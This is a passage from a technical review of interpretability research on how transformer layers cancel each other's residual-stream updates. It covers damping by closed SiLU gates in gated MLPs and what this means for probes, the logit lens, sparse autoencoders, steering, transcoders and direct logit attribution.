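for values of $\alpha$ from $-1$, which removes the update, to $1$, which doubles it. They then measured the cosine between $v$ and whatever the next layer wrote. The more of $v$ they put in, the more the next layer wrote against it, and the relationship was close to linear. They plot five randomly chosen tokens and report the same pattern at every layer where the opposition occurs. So the later update depends on the earlier one, and the two do not merely follow from a shared cause. Of the two MLPs in the two-dimensional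 example, one responding to attention's update and one ignoring it, real layers resemble the responding one.

At $\alpha = -1$, which removes the previous layer's update, the cosine turned positive, most clearly in early layers. This means the next layer wrote some of the same content itself. Patrawala and colleagues connect this with self-repair, but caution that removing one layer's update puts the stream in a state that does not occur in normal use.

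The second experiment used the layer's Jacobian, the matrix $J$ for which a small change $\Delta$ in the layer's input changes its update by about $J\Delta$. The symmetric part of this matrix, $(J + J^\top)/2$, has perpendicular eigenvectors. If the input changes by one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, about $1 + \lambda$ units remain along that direction after the layer adds its update. With an eigenvalue of $-1$, the layer removes the change along that direction completely. With 0, it leaves that component as it was, and with $+0.5$, it increases one unit to 1.5.

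In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues took 50 combinations of token and layer at which adjacent updates opposed each other. For each, they selected the 50 eigenvectors that accounted for the largest share of the previous update, together at least 15% of its variance. The eigenvalues of these eigenvectors formed two clusters, near $-1$ and near $+0.5$. At 50 other combinations, where adjacent updates did not oppose each other, the eigenvalues had a single peak at zero.

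The result rules out uniform shrinking, because there would be only one cluster if the next layer shrank the whole update by one factor. Patrawala and colleagues also concluded that the layer selectively corrects its predecessor. To support that conclusion, they needed to compare the layer's effect on the update with its effect on other vectors, which they did not do. A layer may have the same mixed effect on any vector passed through it.

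### Splitting the next layer's response

Dam and Gopalakrishnan supplied the comparison, starting from a split of the next layer's update into three parts. Let $v$ be the earlier layer's update and $\hat v$ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. The next layer's attention writes $a$, and its MLP reads $x'$ and writes $m(x')$. To find out how much of the MLP's update depends on $v$, they ran the MLP again with $v$ subtracted from its input and everything else unchanged. This gives three numbers, each a fraction of the length of $v$:

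$$A = \frac{\hat v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat v \cdot m(x' - v)}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad D = \frac{\hat v \cdot \big(m(x' - v) - m(x')\big)}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

$A$ is what attention writes along the earlier update. $C$, the co-writing, is what the MLP writes along that update when it is absent from the input. $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along it when it is present. In $C - D$ the terms with $v$ removed drop out and leave the MLP's actual projection, so

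$$\frac{\hat v \cdot (a + m(x'))}{\lVert v \rVert} = A + C - D$$

Along the first coordinate of the two-dimensional example, where attention writes 3 and the MLP writes $-2.5$, the responding MLP has $C = 0$ and $D = 5/6$, while the independent MLP has $C = -5/6$ and $D = 0$. The split therefore distinguishes two models with identical activations.

The equation is true by construction, and "the layers cancel when $D$ exceeds $A + C$" only restates it. But the size of each part can be informative. The table gives averages over the early and middle layers, with the same controls for oversized coordinates and shared components as before.

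| Model | Gated MLP | Attention ($A$) | Co-writing ($C$) | Damping ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 |
| OLMo-1B | Yes | −0.037 | 0.180 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | −0.087 | 0.215 | 0.273 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.151 |
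| Phi-3-mini | Yes | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Yes | 0.022 | 0.114 | 0.145 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Yes | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 |
| Pythia-160m | No | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 |
| GPT-2 medium | No | 0.089 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
| OPT-1.3B | No | 0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 |

Co-writing is positive in every model, meaning that the next MLP would write some of the same content if the previous update were missing. This matches the positive cosine at $\alpha = -1$ in the scaling experiment. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP would write 27.5% of the update if it were missing. The update's presence lowers this by 49.7 percentage points, so the MLP instead removes about 22% of the update.

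Damping also varies more between models than the other terms do. Across these fourteen models and the two ReLU conversions of Llama-2-7B, its standard deviation is 0.146, compared with 0.069 for $A + C$. It also changes more during training. In OLMo-1B, damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304 between 2 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. Cancellation began roughly when damping overtook the other two terms.

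Subtracting $v$ from the MLP's input is an artificial change, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked whether the result depends on how they made it. The response was nearly proportional to the change when they removed half of $v$ or added half as much again. Letting attention also respond to the removal gave 0.91 to 1.05 times as much damping. When they removed only the part of $v$ that doesn't affect the stream's length at the normalisation step, 81% to 99% of the damping remained in the gated models, so the change in length accounts for less than a fifth of it.

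### How a closed gate subtracts

Something in the MLP must produce the damping, and in gated models it comes mainly from neurons that look inactive. A gated MLP computes

$$m(x') = \sum_k \phi(g_k \cdot z)\,(r_k \cdot z)\,o_k$$

Each neuron $k$ has gate, input and output weight vectors $g_k$, $r_k$ and $o_k$. The neuron computes the dot product $r_k \cdot z$ with the normalised stream $z$, multiplies it by the activated gate, and writes the result along $o_k$. The gate is closed when $g_k \cdot z$ is zero or negative.

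With ReLU as the function $\phi$, a closed gate outputs exactly zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Most current models use SiLU (also called Swish) or GELU, which are slightly negative for negative inputs. SiLU is $t/(1 + e^{-t})$, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(-1) = -0.27$. Its lowest value is $-0.278$, and GELU's is $-0.170$.

If a neuron's output weight equals its input weight, it writes along the direction it reads. With a reading of 2 and a gate input of $+1$, SiLU gives 0.73 and the neuron writes $+1.46$. With the gate closed by an input of $-1$, SiLU gives $-0.27$ and the neuron writes $-0.54$, which subtracts part of what it read. If the reading were $-2$, the neuron would write $+0.54$ with the same closed gate, which also moves the stream towards zero along that direction. With a reading of 2 and a gate input of $-5$, the neuron subtracts only 0.07, so nearly all of the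 effect comes from gates that are only just closed.

The sign of a neuron's effect thus depends on its weights and on its gate:

| Output weight | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Along the input weight (strengthening) | Adds to what it reads | Subtracts a small part of it |
| Against the input weight (weakening) | Subtracts from what it reads | Adds a small part of it |

Gerstner and Schütze described this reversal in individual neurons. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine between its input and output weights is above 0.5, and a depletion neuron if it is below $-0.5$. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes against the word "again". But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word and already weakly present in the stream, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces "again". Earlier work often treated the gate's activation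 function as practically equivalent to ReLU, which would have hidden the effect.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan take the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" from *Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026). They report that it found weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gates are negative. They use the terms more broadly than the thresholds of $\pm 0.5$ would allow, counting a neuron as strengthening if its input and output weights are aligned at all after adjusting for the normalisation's gain. By that standard, 53% to 91% of neurons in the early and middle layers of the ten gated models are strengthening. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed.

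A single closed neuron contracts only the direction it reads. But an MLP has thousands of neurons reading in different directions, and their small subtractions add up. For a random direction at right angles to the stream, closed strengthening neurons contribute an average damping of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{(n-1)\,\lVert x' \rVert}\sum_{k} -\phi(g_k \cdot z)\,\big((\gamma \odot o_k)\cdot r_k\big)$$

with the sum taken over those neurons. Since $\phi$ is negative for a closed gate and the second factor is positive for a strengthening neuron, every term adds to the damping. In all ten gated models this sum makes up at least 59% of the MLP's average damping.

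The same neurons also account for most of the damping of the previous layer's update. Their share of $D$ ranges from 71% to 140%, and it can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons contribute with the opposite sign. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, closed strengthening neurons contribute 0.531, open strengthening neurons $-0.045$ and weakening neurons 0.011, for a total of 0.497. Closed weakening neurons contribute almost nothing in any of the ten models, so any strong effect they have is on something other than the opposition between layers.

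Gerstner and Schütze's main result is that enrichment neurons dominate the early and middle layers. They suggested that these neurons add related facts to what the stream already contains, such as adding "Dublin" to "Ireland". The neurons may do that when the gate is open, but at most tokens the gate is closed, and the same neurons then shrink what they read.

### Is the previous update singled out?

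If a layer corrects mistakes in the previous layer's update, its MLP should damp that update more than comparable vectors from elsewhere. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared small changes to the MLP's input at each token along several directions, including the previous layer's update at that token, that layer's update at another token in the same document, and a random direction.

In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the token's own update slightly less than the other token's, with ratios from 0.88 to 0.99. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damping was 0.474 for the token's own update, 0.506 for the other token's and 0.456 for a random direction. The ordering was the same with updates taken from a different document. In nine of the models, the damping of the token's own update was within 9% of the damping of a random direction. In Phi-3-mini, it was 20% higher.

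They then repeated the Jacobian experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the original text and the original rule for choosing tokens and layers. For each vector they took the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of it:

| Vector passed through the layer | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Overall response along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own previous update | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
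| Same layer's update at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The two clusters appear for the token's own update, as Patrawala and colleagues reported, but another token's update also has many eigenvalues at both ends. The pattern is therefore evidence of how the layer responds to layer updates in general.

The other half of the original finding, the single peak at zero where adjacent updates didn't oppose each other, may come from how the groups were chosen. A layer that contracts most directions at a token will also tend to produce a negative cosine there, so grouping cases by cosine also tends to group them by how strongly the layer contracts directions in general. In the group with cosines near zero, the overall response was $-0.125$ for the token's own update and $-0.131$ for both the other token's update and a random direction.

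These results don't fully rule out propose-and-reject. The strongest components of a token's own update fall on amplified directions nearly twice as often as those of another token's update (29% against 16%), perhaps because the next layer builds on the parts of an update that suit the token. More importantly, all these comparisons use whole updates. A layer could remove "thousand" and keep "million" while damping the whole update no more than it would any other vector. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that testing for this would require splitting the updates into recognisable features. But their results do undermine the inference from negative cosines, or from the two clusters, to rejection.

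### Training the closed side away

If closed gates cause the cancellation, removing their negative output should end it. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed side to zero in every MLP of a trained model, the damping nearly vanished, but the loss (the average negative natural log-probability of the correct next token) rose to between 3.9 and 13.3 nats. The models had stopped working, so we can learn little from removing the output this abruptly.

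They therefore removed it gradually while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens. They multiplied the output of every closed gate by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 over about the first half of this training and then stayed at 0. A control model started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, with its activation function unchanged.

| Model after further training | Adjacent-layer cosine, start | Cosine, end | Damping, end | Loss, end |
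|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, closed side removed | −0.184 | +0.021 | −0.002 | 2.888 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, control | −0.184 | −0.170 | 0.320 | 2.723 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, closed side removed | −0.222 | +0.148 | −0.079 | 3.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, control | −0.222 | −0.181 | 0.438 | 2.767 |

In both models, the cancellation disappeared when the side was closed and remained in the control. The Qwen figures are averages over three runs that agreed closely, while the Llama-3.2-1B figures come from only one run.

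The modified models were also worse at predicting text. Their loss was higher than the control's by 0.165 nats for Qwen and 0.341 for Llama, which means their perplexity was about 18% and 41% higher. A gentler test on all ten gated models suggests that the cancellation disappeared because the negative output was missing, not because the models were generally damaged. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set to zero the half of the gate outputs that were smallest in magnitude, most of which came from closed gates. Damping fell to between 74% and 89% of its original value, and the cosine rose in every model. When they instead zeroed open gates at random until the loss was equally high, damping stayed within 2% of its original value.

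The two ReLU conversions of Llama-2-7B provide similar evidence. Each still works as a language model with about 11% of the original's average damping. However, they also differ from the original in other ways, including the training data for one of them, and cancellation in the original Llama-2-7B is already weak.

A model trained for trillions of tokens with one activation function will perform worse when part of that function is removed, whatever that part did, so the loss gaps are weak evidence that cancellation is useful. Training from scratch is a fairer test. In models of 51 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, removing the closed side cut the average damping to 32% and made no detectable difference to the loss (3.439 without it and 3.441 with it). However, none of those models showed cancellation, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that they would have missed a difference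 of less than about 0.01 nats. It is therefore still unknown whether the contraction helps a large model.

### How models without gates reach damping

Pythia-160m has no gates, yet its damping of 0.361 is higher than that of every gated model in the table except Llama-3.2-1B. An ungated MLP computes

$$m(x') = \sum_k \phi(r_k \cdot z + b_k)\,o_k$$

where $b_k$ is a constant. The reading now goes through $\phi$ itself, so the neuron's response to a small change in the reading depends on the slope of $\phi$. In a gated neuron, the value of $\phi$ multiplies the reading and sets the response.

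At an input of $-1$, GELU's value is $-0.16$, but its slope is only $-0.08$. The slope is negative only for inputs below about $-0.75$ and never goes lower than $-0.13$. ReLU's slope is never negative. An ungated neuron that writes along its input direction can therefore shrink the component in that direction only slightly with GELU and not at all with ReLU. Damping has to come from neurons that respond positively to their input and write against it, the kind that Elhage and colleagues had in mind when they conjectured deletion.

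The weights are consistent with this. The median cosine between input and output weights is $-0.36$ in Pythia-160m and about $-0.10$ in GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, and ranges from $+0.04$ to $+0.40$ in the ten gated models. GPT-2 also damps the previous update by 0.141, but its attention and co-writing add 0.319, so its layers reinforce each other overall. OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, has no such damping.

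Gated models can use weakening neurons too. When OLMo-1B began to cancel, nearly all of its average damping came from open weakening neurons, and its median weight cosine was $-0.30$. Closed strengthening neurons took over later, and by 3 trillion tokens the closed side supplied 66% of the average damping. Gated models do not all develop this way, since TinyLlama's neurons were already mostly strengthening at its earliest released checkpoint. A gated model trained from the start without negative gate outputs might still come to cancel through its open neurons, but nobody has trained one long enough to test this.

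### What the contraction leaves unexplained

Contraction explains the damping, but cancellation also depends on the other two terms. Phi-3-mini and OLMoE-1B-7B damp the previous update by similar amounts, 0.148 and 0.118, but Phi-3-mini cancels slightly and OLMoE does not, because OLMoE's co-writing is twice as large. Among the ten gated models, those with more damping also tend to have more co-writing (a correlation of 0.81), which Dam and Gopalakrishnan do not explain. Contraction also doesn't fully explain why attention writes against the previous update in Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, since closed MLP gates can't directly cause this.

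The contraction in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is harder to interpret. A small change along the previous update has a damping of 0.125, twice that for a random direction, but removing the whole update from the MLP's input gives a damping of $-0.013$, practically none. In this model the response to a small change does not predict the response to a large one, so a Jacobian alone would be misleading.

Even where the average contraction is strong, individual directions vary so widely that the average does not predict what will happen to a particular feature. Between 62% and 78% of directions shrink, and the others grow. In every gated model, at least 5% of directions lose more than three quarters of their size in a single MLP, and another 5% grow by at least a third.

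Some components also suppress specific content. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a well-studied case. If earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, an attention head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. On sentences where GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, head 7 in layer 10 does this more strongly than any other head.

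The same head also ranks first on a test that uses repeated sequences of random tokens. Many heads raise the score of the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, but this head lowers it. Among heads that score positively on both the name task and this test, scores on the two are strongly correlated. Since random tokens have no names or grammar, the suppression can't be specific to the name task.

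Copy suppression is a poor explanation for cancellation between layers in general, because GPT-2's adjacent layers reinforce each other on average. The contraction is also a poor explanation for copy suppression, because it comes from MLPs and applies to most directions, whereas the copy-suppression head responds to a particular prediction that matches a particular word in the text. Gerstner and Schütze report that Voita and colleagues found similarly selective neurons in OPT's early layers, which detect specific tokens and then suppress them. Yet OPT-1.3B shows no general damping in the layers that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured. The erasing heads in Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model are also selective.

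*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a preprint on how such behavior develops, examines a stage of training when a model does worse than chance on a task with repeated names. Replacing a selected set of heads at that stage improved the model's answers. Changing the name those heads received changed the name they supported, which suggests that they were copying it. Mature suppression developed only later in training, so a head that suppresses copies may develop after the model has already learned to copy too much.

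## What does cancellation hide from someone reading activations?

A copy of the residual stream stored at one point in the model lacks content that earlier components wrote and then removed, and it includes content that later components will remove. Cancellation hides the removed content from someone who has only the stored copy, but anyone who also has the weights and the input text can rerun the model and recompute every update.

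Different pairs of attention and MLP updates can add up to the same change in the residual stream, so the change alone doesn't reveal what each one wrote. In the two-dimensional example, someone who stores only the state after each layer sees the stream go from $(0, 4)$ to $(0.5, 6)$, a change of $(0.5, 2)$. Attention actually wrote $(3, 1)$ and the MLP wrote $(-2.5, 1)$, but the change would be the same if attention had written $(0.5, 2)$ and the MLP nothing. The change has length 2.1, shorter than either actual update (3.2 and 2.7), so the layer looks less active than it was.

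Storing more states narrows this down:

| Stored at one position | What subtraction gives | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The state after each layer | Each layer's whole update | How attention and the MLP divided it |
| Also the state between attention and the MLP | Each attention update and each MLP update | What each head and each neuron wrote |

Given the model's weights, the residual stream just before an MLP is enough to recompute every neuron in that MLP. Recomputing a layer's attention heads also requires the layer's input at all the earlier positions they read from.

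Some cancellation is not visible in any state of the residual stream. If two heads in the same layer write opposite vectors, the model sums their outputs before the MLP reads anything, so no component reads either vector on its own. The same is true of attention and the MLP in a parallel block.

### Recording before attention, after attention or after the MLP

The state after one layer's MLP is also the state before the next layer's attention, so a sequential block has only two distinct recording points per layer. What they contain depends on which component wrote the cancelled content:

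| State recorded | Attention's update, which the same layer's MLP cancels | The previous layer's update, which this layer's MLP cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | Not yet written | Present |
| After attention | Present | Present |
| After the MLP | Missing | Missing |

In the middle column, only the MLP reads the cancelled content. Attention from later positions can't read it because attention reads the stream only at the start of a layer.

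In the last column, more components can read a feature before it is removed. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature at the word "bank" and layer 6's MLP removes it. Layer 6's attention runs before the MLP, so it can copy the feature from "bank" to any later word. Only one later layer can use such content, as Patrawala and colleagues noted, but because that layer's attention can copy it to many positions, the feature may survive at those words after it is gone from "bank".

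### How much a probe loses

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the text from a state. Most probes are linear, so they read each property along a single direction. Cancellation along that direction doesn't always harm the probe, because its accuracy depends on how large the signal is compared with everything else that varies along the same direction.

Suppose attention writes $+3$ along a direction when a text is French and $-3$ when it isn't, and the rest of the stream varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. If that variation follows a normal distribution, a probe that reads the sign is right 99.9% of the time. The effect of the MLP then depends on what it removes:

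- If it writes back $-5/6$ of attention's update and leaves everything else alone, the signal falls to $\pm 0.5$ and the probe is right only 69% of the time.
- If it shrinks everything along the direction by five sixths, the signal and the other variation fall together, and the probe is still right 99.9% of the time.

In the second case, the loss comes later, when other layers add new variation of the usual size. The contraction that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found in gated models resembles this case more than the first. If it is as general as their measurements suggest, a probe on the state right after an MLP should lose less than you would expect from the amount of cancellation.

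### Token erasure

Probes lose some information abruptly in the early layers of real models. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) used linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify nearby tokens from the state at one position. They trained a separate probe for each layer and offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead, on a random sample of 428,000 tokens.

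Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on the last token of names such as "Star Wars". Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the last token itself and for the tokens before it. Other tokens didn't show this pattern, including the earlier tokens of the same names. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces gave the same result. Llama-2-7b, for example, receives "northeastern" as four fragments, none of which means "north" or "east". They suggest that the model overwrites the fragments as it builds a representation of the whole word or name.

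The drop in accuracy is better established than this interpretation. A score based on the drop between layers 1 and 9 was used to pick out sequences that each model seems to treat as units. For Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia articles, 45% of those sequences were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b the figure was only 5%, though its list also included longer expressions and pieces of code, which may reflect its larger token vocabulary.

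Token erasure also does not measure cancellation. A low score from these probes means the token's identity no longer stands out along the directions that carry it in ordinary text. An opposing update could cause that, but so could a large amount of new content along the same directions. The model might also have moved the information elsewhere.

### Content that moves to another direction

A component can move content from one direction to another in a single update. If the MLP reads 3 along the first axis, then writes $-3$ there and $+3$ along a third axis, it cancels attention's update on the first axis but preserves the content on the third. A probe trained before the MLP and reused after it would miss this content, even though a probe trained on the new state would detect it at full strength.

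Retraining a linear probe doesn't always recover the removed feature. Let $s$ be $+1$ for French and $-1$ otherwise, and let $t$ be $+1$ for formal and $-1$ for informal, with all four combinations equally common. If the MLP removes $s$ and writes the product $st$ in its place, no weighted sum of $st$ and $t$ correlates with $s$. But a probe that can multiply the two recovers $s$ exactly, because $st \cdot t = s$.

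Oskin found something like this relocation in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained for the preprint. The bottom two layers remove the input token from the direction of its own embedding, so a researcher who looked only in that direction would think the model no longer represented the token. Oskin put different tokens at the same position in many contexts and measured how much of the variance in what attention reads at that position was due to the token. Above the bottom layer, the token accounted for 61% to 98% of the variance, depending on the layer.

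The choice of directions also matters for reading the weights. When Oskin used the model's vocabulary to predict which eight tokens most strongly activate an MLP neuron, the predictions were right 7% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Using the average state that each token produces at the neuron's own layer instead raised this to 59%, so the weights contained information that the vocabulary directions missed.

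### Deleting an update after the model has used it

An experiment on small sorting models shows that an update can leave the stream at almost no cost to the predictions. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to output a list of distinct numbers in ascending order. The final stream is

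$$e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$$

where $e$ is the embedding and the subscripts give the layer. Of 40 trained models, 17 needed the second attention layer in order to sort. In those 17, the researchers subtracted $a_1$ from the stream as soon as the first MLP had read it. Everything after that point, including the final output, ran on a stream without it.

In each of the 17 models, the predicted number stayed the same at no less than 98.5% of the output positions, and at 99.9% on average. An MLP that added $-a_1$ to its usual update would have had exactly the same effect. Someone reading the stream after such an MLP would not find $a_1$ in it, even though the model still relied on the information from attention.

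That information was in $m_1$. In a related test, Gatmiry and colleagues gave the second attention layer only $m_1$ as input. In 13 models, accuracy on whole sequences fell by at most 0.05%, but in two others the second attention layer used other parts of the stream as well.

Later components don't always absorb an earlier update so completely. When the researchers removed $m_1$ from the final output only, after the second layer had used it, 12 of the 17 models kept at least 91% of their predictions. The other five kept between 2% and 47%, and four of those had the largest vocabulary, 1,024 numbers. Each model has to be tested to find out whether its output still depends on an earlier update, even when the models were trained on the same task.

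The researchers removed these updates themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can do without an update it has already used, not that trained models cancel such updates. Language models also have many more layers that might use the same content again, so the 99.9% figure may not hold for them.

### How long an update persists

To see how much of an early update is still visible at the end of the network, Oskin added a chosen vector, a tenth as long as the stream typically is at that depth, to the stream at 10% of the positions. Oskin then took the cosine between this vector and the resulting change in the final state, relative to an unmodified run.

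The cosine was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector, for those added before layer 11, the last layer. Early additions also spread more to other positions. When Oskin added vectors at the bottom of the network, positions that received no vector changed 40% as much as those that did. This fell to 4% when the vectors were added just before the last layer.

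A cosine of 0.11 doesn't mean that the model removed 89% of the vector. If the vector $w$ has length 1, the final change is $kw + r$, where $k$ is the fraction of $w$ that remains and $r$ is everything the later layers did differently at right angles to $w$. The cosine is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2}}$$

This comes to 0.11 both when $k = 1$ and $\lVert r \rVert = 9$, where the model has removed nothing, and when $k = 0.1$ and $\lVert r \rVert = 0.9$, where it has cancelled 90% of the vector. Oskin favours the first reading, in which early content stays in the stream but later additions outweigh it.

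When a vector was added before layer 3, its cosine with the resulting change in the residual stream fell from 0.89 one layer later to 0.25 nine layers later. The share of the change orthogonal to the vector rose from 0.45 to 0.97, but this is the same measurement in another form, because the squares of the cosine and the orthogonal share always add up to 1. We can't tell from either number whether later layers cancelled the vector or buried it under other changes. The projection ratio would separate the two because it gives $k$ directly.

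Random vectors kept their direction best at every depth Oskin tested, probably because no component had learned to respond to them. A model's own updates may keep their direction less well. The tested model also has no gated MLPs. In the released GPT-2 models, which share its basic design, adjacent layers reinforce each other. Updates could fade faster in a gated model with strong damping.

### The logit lens

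The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Because the lens reads along the readout directions, its result depends heavily on where the researcher applies it. In the two-dimensional example, with normalisation left out, it gives 3 after attention and 0.5 after the MLP. A researcher who applies it only after whole layers misses the 3, while one who applies it after attention might conclude that the prediction was settled, even though the MLP then cancels most of that value.

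An empty reading is even harder to interpret, because it can occur without any cancellation. In Oskin's model, the predicted token doesn't appear along the readout directions until layer 8 of 12, even though the prediction depends on work done in earlier layers. That work lies along other directions, so the lens doesn't show it.

Oskin also showed that content invisible to the lens can still affect the prediction. A vector unrelated to a target word promoted the word by a factor of only 1.1 when added at layer 8. Oskin then altered a neuron at layer 10 so that this vector would activate it and its output would promote the word. The altered neuron had no effect without the vector (a factor of 1.0), but together they promoted the word by a factor of 3.5.

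### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. An autoencoder trained on the state after each layer never receives the content that the layer's MLP cancelled. An autoencoder trained on attention's output does receive that content, but researchers can't tell from its features which ones the MLP will remove.

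Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation explains why many features seem unspecific. A layer's output contains both content that will last and content that the next layer will cancel, and an autoencoder trained at one layer can't separate the two. They cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that a language model rated more than half of active features as irrelevant to the text or only vaguely related to it. Patrawala and colleagues did not test whether cancellation causes this, and inaccurate labels could produce the same result.

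The suggestion also depends on the next layer selectively removing wrong features. If MLPs shrink most of what they read, a feature that shrinks is no more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't. A direct test would compare how much the next layer shrinks relevant and irrelevant features of equal strength. If the suggestion is right, the irrelevant ones should shrink more.

### Steering

Steering means adding a vector to the stream, or amplifying a feature, to change what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues found that effective steering could require up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the extra strength is needed to overcome correction by the next layer. In their experiments, this correction began to weaken once they amplified the previous update to more than twice its size. They propose using the layer's Jacobian to find directions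 it doesn't correct and steering along those, but they haven't tried this.

An unselective contraction would weaken steering too, and the amount it removes would also level off as the steering vector grows. Normalisation fixes the length of the MLP's input, which limits how much the MLP can write, so beyond some steering strength the MLP must remove a smaller fraction of the vector.

The contraction in one layer can't easily explain a factor of ten. In gated models, the average contraction is 15% to 46%, so offsetting a single MLP takes only 1.2 to 1.9 times the strength. A factor of ten would take about fourteen MLPs in a row at 15% contraction, or about four at 46%, though the contraction along a single direction can differ widely from the average.

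In Oskin's results, the effect of steering grew roughly in proportion to the activation added, with no sign of a threshold below which steering did almost nothing. There would be such a threshold if the next layer could fully correct small changes. Multiplying a component's activation by 2, 4 and 8 moved the tokens it promotes by 0.30, 0.89 and 1.77. This adds 1, 3 and 7 times the original activation, so the effect per unit added was 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. But this was the same ungated 12-layer model, and a model whose layers strongly oppose each other might behave differently.

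### Transcoders

A transcoder also learns a dictionary of sparse features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input. That input is the residual stream after attention, the only point where the stream contains the part of attention's update that the MLP cancels. A transcoder can therefore learn a feature that detects this part and cancels it, which an autoencoder trained only on the layer's output cannot do.

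Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders reconstruct activations more faithfully than autoencoders and give more interpretable features. They add that a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, could represent both a proposal and its later removal. Neither idea has been tested as an explanation of the result.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that a transcoder trained on a gated MLP must also reproduce the MLP's general contraction. A feature that writes against what it reads might therefore be part of that contraction and carry no information about which content was wrong. They advise accounting for the contraction before treating such a feature as a correction, though they haven't tested how much difference this makes. One way to account for it would be to check whether the MLP opposes the feature's direction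 more strongly than random directions at the same token.

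## How does cancellation distort the direct contribution to a logit?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores a component by what its own update adds to a chosen logit, so an update gets full credit even if a later component removes it. The best-documented case in a trained model is in a four-layer transformer, where six attention heads erase almost all of an earlier head's output. In larger models, so many of the scores for one prediction oppose each other that a researcher can count dozens or tens of thousands of responsible components, depending on which total they divide the scores by.

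### Deriving the score

DLA splits the logit of a single token $t$ in the same way as the margin between two answers. With $x$ for the final stream, $\rho$ for its root-mean-square size, $\gamma$ for the learned gain and $U_t$ for the token's unembedding vector, the embedding $e$ and the updates $u_i$ each supply one term:

$$\mathrm{logit}(t) = \frac{(\gamma \odot U_t)\cdot x}{\rho} = \frac{(\gamma \odot U_t)\cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_i \frac{(\gamma \odot U_t)\cdot u_i}{\rho}$$

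Each term in the last sum is one component's DLA score. These scores and the embedding's term add up exactly to the logit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* compared the sum with the margins that two real models computed and found an average error below 0.05 nats in both.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls holding $\rho$ at its value from the actual run a fixed-scale approximation. Because $\rho$ depends on every update, a component's score differs slightly from the change in the logit that removing its update would cause, even if all later updates stayed the same.

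In the two-dimensional example, the final stream is $(0.5, 6)$, so $\rho$ is 4.26 and attention's contribution of 3 becomes a score of 0.70. If the MLP's output doesn't depend on attention's update, removing that update leaves the stream at $(-2.5, 5)$. This reduces $\rho$ to 3.95, so the logit falls by 0.75 rather than 0.70. An update at right angles to the readout direction has a score of zero, but it lengthens the stream and so shrinks every logit.

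These errors are usually modest. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the rescaling as the mildest of three problems with direct scores, because it is roughly the same for every head at a given step and so doesn't change their ranking. The other two problems come from later components and are worse for heads in early layers.

### Why an exact sum can't identify causes

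DLA uses only the unembedding and the activations from one run, so it gives the same scores for both versions of the worked example. With normalisation left out again, attention scores $+3$ and the MLP scores $-2.5$. If the MLP's output doesn't depend on attention's update, removing that update would lower the logit by 3, as attention's score suggests. If the MLP responds to the update, removing it would lower the logit by only 0.5, so the score is six times too high.

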